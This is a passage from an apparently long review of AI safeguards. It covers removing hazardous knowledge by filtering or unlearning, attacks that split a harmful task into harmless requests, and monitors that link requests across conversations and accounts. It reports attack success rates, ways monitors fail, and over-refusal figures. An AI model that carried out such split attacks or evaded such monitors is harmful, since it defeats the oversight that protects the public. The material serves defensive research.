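A filter that deletes only explicit statements of a fact is therefore unlikely to keep a capable model from learning it. Topic filters like the one in *Deep Ignorance* are less vulnerable to this problem, but they can still miss hints in documents on other subjects, such as descriptions of standard laboratory procedures.

### How many premises to remove

An intervention that removes only one fact leaves in place the premises from which the model can infer it, and one broad enough to remove those premises also removes ordinary knowledge. How serious this problem is depends on how many premises the model has. A private person's birthplace may follow from only one or two other statements, which a developer could remove while losing little else. A famous family relationship can be inferred in dozens of ways, and blocking them all means losing true and harmless facts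 about other people.

Dangerous technical facts are the hardest case because many of the premises they can be inferred from are textbook science. A minimum cut is the most sensible compromise so far, but it blocks only the inference paths that the search has found. Developers who leave the premises in the model are relying on it not to combine them, which becomes riskier as models get better at reasoning.

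## Whether interventions hold when a harmful task is split into harmless requests

A model can infer a deleted fact by combining its premises, and a user can do the same with the answers to separate questions, such as the three textbook questions about the 75-year-old patient and warfarin. A pharmacology student might ask any of the three, so a safeguard would usually be wrong to block them.

Splitting a harmful task across several messages is a problem for any intervention that judges one message at a time, whether it targets strings, kinds of request or categories of content. Each message may be harmless on its own. By contrast, a reworded or translated request is still harmful, and a better classifier could recognise it.

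### Why permissible answers can add up

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, set out the general argument. They define censorship as a rule that lets a text through if it belongs to a set *P* of permissible texts, and otherwise replaces it with a member of *P*, such as a refusal. Suppose that a forbidden text *w* consists of permissible parts:

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ), with every *e*ᵢ in *P*.

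Here *S* is the structure, or how the parts fit together. A user who knows *S* can request each part in a separate conversation and assemble *w* afterwards. The rule is correct to permit each part, because it checks one part at a time without access to *S* or the other parts. Any forbidden text can be divided into permissible parts if it is split finely enough, since all text consists of letters and a useful model must be able to write letters.

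The example of letters poses little practical risk, because someone who knows which letters to request, and in what order, already has the text. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the attack works only for a user who knows the structure and the right questions but lacks the answers, and they say the risk needs assessing case by case. They also note that a user might learn the structure from the model itself.

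### Who gains from splitting a task

The user's own ability matters a great deal, because someone who can already do the whole task gains nothing from a model's help (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*). The paper studies an attacker with access to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that usually complies. It tests 300 requests for programs with a deliberate security flaw, using GPT-4 as the judge.

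Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded on 43% of the requests. Opus alone succeeded on none, and Llama alone on 2%, or 3% when it did the task in parts. So splitting helped little without the capable model's knowledge. The weak model mattered too, since replacing it with the smaller Llama 2 13B cut the joint success rate to 4%. These models are old, and today's weak models are much better.

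An attack of this kind calls for a different measure of harm, because no single answer is a failure. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure what the user learns. If *p*₀ is the probability that the attacker's model gives to the correct answer before questioning the other model, and *p*₁ the probability afterwards, the leakage is

*p*₁ log(*p*₁/*p*₀).

With natural logarithms, a ninefold rise from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a leakage score of 1.98, while a ninefold rise from 0.001 to 0.009 gives only 0.02. On biology questions from WMDP that a safety filter had flagged, split questions leaked 0.95 on average, compared with 0.43 for an automated jailbreak. The split questions also set off the filter less often. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any safeguard that guarantees a limit on this leakage makes the model less useful, because harmless users want the same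 information.

WMDP is a weak test of refusals, though. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9% of its questions without refusing. They therefore built a harder set of 50 multiple-choice biology questions from 4,800 generated candidates. They chose questions that weak models usually got wrong, that safety-trained models refused, and to which three capable models without such refusals gave the same answer. They then compared direct questions, four kinds of jailbreak and split questions. A weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the split questions and combined the answers.

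| Model questioned | Direct question | Best jailbreak | Split questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting outperformed jailbreaks most clearly on GPT-5, which withstood the jailbreaks best. But the increase from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the attacker's gain, because refusals count as wrong answers and the attacker could have guessed instead. A fairer baseline is the score Qwen got alone, which was near guessing level. The answer key is also based on agreement between models, not expert judgement.

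These results bear on both of the argument's assumptions. Qwen couldn't answer the questions itself but could work out useful things to ask, so an attacker may need less knowledge of the structure than the argument suggests. On WMDP, where the capable model was willing to answer directly, splitting a question gave worse results than asking it whole. Splitting helps by getting around refusals, so there is no reason to do it when the model doesn't refuse.

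### Agents that refuse the whole and perform the parts

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (*Hidden in Plain Sight*, 2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. The tasks come from 101 templates they wrote by hand. Each template is a chain of dependent steps in a simulated company's systems.

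Seven agents received each task whole and then as three to nine separate requests, six on average. Between requests, the researchers cleared the conversation but kept the agent's changes to files and databases. Three safety classifiers judged about 97% of the requests harmless when given each one on its own. A task counted as refused if the agent declined any part of it, and as completed only if the outcome passed every check. Three quarters of these checks were fixed rules, and a language model judged at least part of the rest.

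| | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, six agents | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Completed, six agents | 2.8% or less | 42.7–68.3% |
| Completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Across the six agents, errors in carrying out the task caused 67.9% to 97.2% of the failures on split tasks, and refusals caused the rest. Safety training therefore prevented few of these attacks. More reliable agents might complete more of them, though the recent GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking.

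If each request is harmless on its own, an agent that judges requests individually should refuse almost none of them, so the low refusal rates don't show poor judgement. More refusal training on single requests would mostly teach the agent to refuse ordinary office work.

### Judging a user's history

The natural response is to judge all of a user's requests together instead of judging each message separately. An exchange classifier already does this on a small scale when it catches fragments that the model reassembles within one exchange. Catching a split task may require a record of many conversations. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets by giving it small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic had to connect separate sessions to identify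 the operation.

The 2025 covert-misuse benchmark compared how well detectors catch jailbreaks and harmful tasks split into harmless questions. It measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judging one prompt at a time, the classifier Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but 0.60 on split questions. Training it on examples of these attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

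Brown and colleagues then kept a list of each user's most suspicious prompts, up to 30, and had a model judge the list as a whole. This raised the AUC of Llama-3-70B from 0.71 to 0.86, but that of the trained Llama Guard only from 0.76 to 0.79. Keeping the most suspicious prompts worked better than keeping the most recent ones, because unrelated requests soon push suspicious prompts off a list of recent ones. But false alarms rose considerably when harmful prompts were a small share of a user's traffic.

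Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors that follow an agent through a single conversation. They used 582 conversations in which the agent completes a harmful task split into harmless requests, and 583 harmless counterparts. They recorded when each monitor first raised an alarm. The harm window runs from when the agent first commits to something harmful until it carries out the user's overall goal. The table gives each monitor's best results when it raises false alarms on at most 10% of harmless conversations.

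| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag in the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| All the tasks so far, taken together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, given the conversation so far | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations selected from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Context helps, but the monitor without it also did well, probably in part because the agent often took an openly harmful step several requests before the end. That made these tasks easier to detect than tasks split into truly harmless requests would be. A single model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools.

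Most of the badly timed flags came too early. An early flag still stops the attack, so the last column matters less for safety alone than it seems to. But the early flags often fell on harmless preparatory steps, which suggests that the monitors were partly reacting to a suspicious subject. The monitors also did badly when the agent refused to take the first harmful step. Even when told to judge the agent's actions, they flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations on most of the models tested.

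A 10% false-alarm rate would be far too high for automatic blocking. Anthropic's probe-based classifier system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and 10% is 200 times that rate. A company could send flagged conversations to human reviewers instead, but the reviewers would have to read 100,000 for every million harmless conversations.

A monitor that checks only one conversation or account at a time fails when a user spreads the task over several accounts. The 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues therefore groups similar requests from different accounts as they arrive. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reviews them together. These reviews are rare, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

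They tested the new monitor on cybersecurity exercises that one model divided among several others, hidden in 100 times as many harmless conversations. It detected 65.8% of the attacks and a standard monitor detected 55%, both with false alarms on 1.47% of harmless conversations. With only ten times as much harmless traffic, the new monitor detected between 81% and 87%, at false-alarm rates of 2.4% to 3.1%. Its advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, which is discouraging because the share of attacks in real traffic is presumably far below one in 100.

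Six people with full access to the monitor then attacked it for two months. It caught all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation. Brown and colleagues concede that an attacker who works hard to disguise the pieces can still hide evidence and complete part of a task. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that monitoring across requests can work if the service knows which requests belong together, but that otherwise the service cannot stop attackers without also blocking ordinary users.

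### Removing a piece the task needs

Removing knowledge from the model avoids the problem of linking requests. If a task depends on a specialised fact that the model never learned, the user has to find that fact elsewhere, no matter how innocent the question sounds or how many accounts the user has.

But a harmful task may need only knowledge that developers meant to keep. The filters in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, were meant to spare general knowledge, which the requests in a split task often ask for. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024) asked two models 100 harmless questions related to the harmful knowledge they had unlearned. The models gave detailed and useful answers to 97% and 99% of them. This is a success by the usual standard, because the method did little collateral damage, but it also means that much of the material may still be available to someone assembling a harmful answer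 from harmless ones.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, where developers care more about what users can get from a model than about the knowledge it contains. They still consider filtering the safer option as long as safeguards added after training remain weak.

No one appears to have published a test of a filtered or unlearned model on split tasks. The nearest evidence concerns attacks that work towards a forbidden answer over several turns. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), one such attack raised an unlearned Zephyr-7B's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 26.6% to 54.1%. On a Llama-3-8B model unlearned with a different method, accuracy fell from 27.4% to 24.7%, so the attack recovered nothing. These experiments test whether a conversation can bring back suppressed knowledge. A split task can succeed without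 that knowledge, using what the developers deliberately left in the model.

DecompBench offers slight evidence for removal. It also tested a Llama model with eight billion weights whose refusals had been stripped out. The model refused none of the 253 whole tasks but wasn't capable enough to complete any of them. However, it was weak in general and received only whole tasks. The agents' tasks mostly required ordinary work with databases, files and messages, which a developer can't filter out of a model meant for office work. Removal has a better chance in biology, where a task is more likely to depend on a few rare facts. Researchers could use the covert-misuse questions to test removal directly, by replacing the capable model with filtered and unfiltered versions of one model and measuring how much each helped Qwen.

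## What a broader target costs, and which harms it fits

The main argument for narrow targets is that a wider target removes more useful knowledge along with more dangerous knowledge. For example, a developer could remove all of virology from a model to make a biology task that has been split into parts much harder, but vaccine researchers would lose the same knowledge.

### Why dangerous and useful knowledge go together

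Dangerous and useful knowledge are *entangled* when they share vocabulary, facts and skills, so that changing one also changes the other. An engineer who checks a router's software for flaws uses the same terms, the same facts about computer memory and much the same skill at reading code as an attacker.

In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) gives three reasons why this happens inside a model. Harmless and hazardous texts use the same technical words, so the model starts by representing them similarly. Its early and middle layers build general concepts that both kinds of text need, and the difference in purpose appears mostly in later layers. Models also store more features than they have dimensions, so the same weights serve several concepts.

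In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that entanglement limits unlearning. A capability arises from combining many pieces of knowledge, often harmless and from different fields, so there may be no single dangerous piece to remove. The danger also depends on the user, since security professionals need details of vulnerabilities as much as attackers do. They conclude that unlearning is better suited to privacy requests, which concern identifiable records, than to controlling capabilities.

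They also argue that other safeguards may depend on some of the knowledge that developers want to remove. For example, a model that no longer understands security vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them. There is little experimental evidence for this, and Rathi and Radford's results count partly against it, because their model without medical knowledge learned to refuse health questions more readily than an unfiltered one. But recognising a subject is easier than finding a flaw in a program, which requires the missing knowledge.

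### Damage to neighbouring subjects

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far the damage from unlearning spreads. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and made 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. After unlearning each set, they tested the model on that set, on other passages about the same subject and on the other nine subjects. The table shows the average results for gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text.

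| Text tested | Perplexity, after ÷ before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same subject | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other subjects | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

To compare the damage with the forgetting, Su and colleagues divide the logarithms of these increases:

*ρ* = log(increase on other text) / log(increase on the forget set).

A value of 0 means no damage, and 1 means the other text was damaged as much as the target. The averages in the table give about 0.78 for text on the same subject and 0.52 for text on other subjects. This is close to a worst case, because plain gradient ascent does nothing to protect other text. With NPO and a third method, perplexity on the forget set rose by no more than 65%, so those models had less damage to other text, but they also forgot less of the target.

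Developers may be able to estimate the damage in advance. A statistical model using features such as the similarity between two sets of text accounted for 71% of the variation in *ρ* on a subject it hadn't trained on.

Removing even a short list of facts can badly damage a model's knowledge of related facts. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to remove 25 facts about the 1986 *Challenger* disaster from a small Llama model. The original model correctly answered 44% of questions about other facts to do with the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. Unlearning with an older dataset reduced this to between 0% and 16% across six methods.

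Much of the wider damage came from the choice of training examples. Peleg and colleagues built a new training set that included questions about the shuttle's other flights, similar accidents and unrelated uses of the same words. With the older training set, combining gradient ascent with ordinary training had cut average accuracy on everything the model should retain from 51.1% to 23.8%. With the new set, accuracy was 45.2%. Four of the other five methods also improved. Writing such examples is feasible for one historical event, but would be far harder for all of virology.

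Restoring harmless knowledge that a model lost during unlearning can also bring back what it was meant to forget. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, took a model that had unlearned harmful answers and trained it on the harmless questions it now failed. Its answers to those questions recovered, but the share of harmful responses to the forget-set prompts rose from zero to 10% with one training objective and 90% with another.

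### Trying to protect harmless science

Ronchetti tried to avoid the damage by restricting how the weights can change, using a projection like AlphaEdit's. His projection protects the main directions of a layer's inputs when the model reads harmless questions on dual-use subjects. Protecting 95% of the variation in those inputs took only 8% of the dimensions on average in the layers he changed, which seemed to leave plenty of room for unlearning hazardous cybersecurity knowledge.

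| | Qwen3.5-4B before | After | Granite-4.2-3B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 22.5% | 3.9% | 78.0% | 66.9% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity | 49.3% | 48.0% | 38.4% | 28.1% |
| Accuracy on general knowledge (MMLU) | 73.9% | 72.9% | 52.4% | 32.3% |

Qwen learned to refuse but kept nearly all of the hazardous knowledge. Granite lost much of that knowledge and even more of its general knowledge. Ronchetti found that general accuracy fell wherever hazardous accuracy fell substantially. The method therefore separates harmful from harmless requests fairly well on some models, but it hasn't removed much hazardous knowledge without also reducing general knowledge.

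### Tests that miss the damage

The test in the second row of that table measures how often the model complies with harmless requests, regardless of the quality of its answers, so it can miss a loss of capability. Granite complied with 99.8% of these requests even after its general-knowledge score fell 20 points.

Broad averages hide losses in a different way, because each subject contributes so little to the score. MMLU has 57 subjects, and if they all counted equally, a fall in virology from 80% to the guessing level of 25% would lower the average by less than one point. Ko and colleagues found something similar in a model that had unlearned hazardous biology with RMU. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%, but 45.7% of its answers to 105 harmless questions on neighbouring topics got the lowest possible quality mark, compared with none before unlearning. The model couldn't write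 a coherent answer about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry.

They also report 98.7%, but this figure comes from 75 questions that a search program selected because the unlearned model failed them. It shows that such failures exist, but not how often users would encounter them.

Splitting MMLU by subject helps only if the test includes the relevant subjects. *Deep Ignorance* reports one subset without any biology and another with only high-school and college biology. Both exclude virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap with the hazardous material, so neither subset can show how much legitimate virology the filter removed.

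Unlearning can also damage answers to harmless questions that share only words or an answer format with the material to be forgotten. Peleg and colleagues asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L, but five of the six unlearned models gave wrong or garbled answers. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests for damage related to format by taking patterns from the answers to be forgotten, such as step-by-step instructions, and applying them to harmless topics.

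### The cost of refusing

Methods that change behaviour have a different drawback, over-refusal, which means refusing legitimate requests. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) compare the two drawbacks, which is rarely done. They collected 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless texts on 68 dual-use concepts, such as encryption and social engineering. They fine-tuned models on both kinds of text, then tried to make them unlearn the harmful kind. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness and for helpfulness. The difference between the two scores measures how well the tested model separates harmful from harmless uses of a concept.

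| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the harmless texts only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Refusal training | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Refusal training lowered helpfulness by 0.19 compared with the model trained only on harmless texts, and by 0.22 on a smaller Qwen model. RMU lowered it slightly less, by 0.15 and 0.16 respectively, but left much more harmful behaviour.

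The comparison favours refusal training, because the refusal-trained model had never learned the harmful answers that the others had to unlearn. Its refusals were short and generic, so better training might have fewer side effects. Kale and Harris excluded subjects such as bioterrorism, and many of the harms they cover, including fraud and disinformation, take little specialised knowledge to commit, so the ranking might be different for virology.

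Over-refusal in commercial systems varies greatly by subject. Anthropic's classifiers blocked about one in 2,000 ordinary exchanges in one test, but Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked.

A wrong refusal has an advantage over lost knowledge, because the user can see it and the developer can correct it without retraining the main model. A model that has lost knowledge may give a fluent wrong answer, and neither the user nor the developer may notice. This favours behavioural methods when the developer keeps control of the weights. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the refusals, so a broad loss of knowledge may be justified.

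*Deep Ignorance* suggests a way to reduce that drawback for companies that keep their weights private. Filtered models can still use information in a prompt, so a company could offer the model to the public but connect it to a database of dual-use research only for trusted users.

### Knowledge and tendencies

Most of the evidence for filtering comes from specialised science. Results for toxic language, such as insults and threats, have been different. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), models trained on more toxic text were better at recognising toxicity and had a more distinct internal representation of it. They produced more toxic language at first, but it was easier to suppress afterwards. Too much toxic data could reduce this benefit.

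Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, also argue against simply deleting harmful text. They scored web pages for safety and had a language model rewrite unsafe ones with explanations. For instance, an image-gallery page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racist violence to a child. They also added examples of refusals, moral lessons and tags that mark harmful passages. Together, these measures lowered the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%, with a modest increase in over-refusal. This result doesn't show the effect of rewriting alone.

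According to *Deep Ignorance*, both studies found that models trained on filtered data and then given safety training were sometimes easier to attack than those trained on unfiltered data. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise describes the effect of harmful training data on safety as sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

*Deep Ignorance* explains the conflict by distinguishing knowledge from tendencies, which it calls propensities. Knowledge of a laboratory method is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a filter can keep it out. A tendency to insult people or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise facts, and a model may have to understand the behaviour to avoid it.

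This seems plausible. A few examples in a prompt can show a model how to be insulting, but they can't teach it a field of science it doesn't know. Rathi and Radford's models could probably also recognize medical questions by their unfamiliar words, whereas an insult can consist entirely of ordinary words.

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, offer an indirect test, since they compared ways of unlearning rather than filtering. They used four models with seven or eight billion weights. A single-layer objective for hazardous knowledge, similar to RMU's, reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. They then trained a probe for toxicity at each of several layers and penalised the model for any component along those directions:

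*L* = average of Σᵢ (*h*ᵢ · *d*ᵢ)²,

where *h*ᵢ is the representation of a toxic text's last token at layer *i* and *d*ᵢ is the direction the probe found there. This reduced toxicity by 6–24%. The directions differed considerably between layers, which helps explain why changing one layer did so little.

The result supports treating knowledge and tendencies differently, but only weakly supports the claim about filtering. The method for knowledge wasn't a clear success. On Llama 3.1 it scored zero on a combined measure of forgetting and general knowledge, so it failed completely on at least one of the two. Atil and colleagues also didn't report whether further training brings the toxicity back.

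### Evidence that would settle the two disagreements

To decide whether narrow targets are worth the gaps they leave, researchers would have to compare methods that protect equally well. They could adjust filtered, unlearned and refusal-trained versions of one model until each gave equally little help to an attacker, once for attackers with access to the weights and once for those without. Virologists and security engineers would then try their ordinary work tasks on each version, and experts would record refusals and wrong answers separately. If removing only a few key facts protected as well as removing the whole subject, and professionals could do more with the resulting model, the narrow target would be the better choice.

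The explanation in *Deep Ignorance* combines two differences between hazardous biology and toxic language. Hazardous biology is more precise, and it is also much rarer in training data. Researchers could separate these differences by adding a rare tendency and equally rare invented facts to a training set. The tendency could be an unusual style of flattery that appears only on a few invented websites. They would filter out both, then test how many examples it takes to bring each back. If the flattery returned after a few examples and the facts didn't, the distinction between knowledge and tendencies would hold. If filtering kept both out equally well, rarity would be the better explanation, and developers could filter out some tendencies after all.
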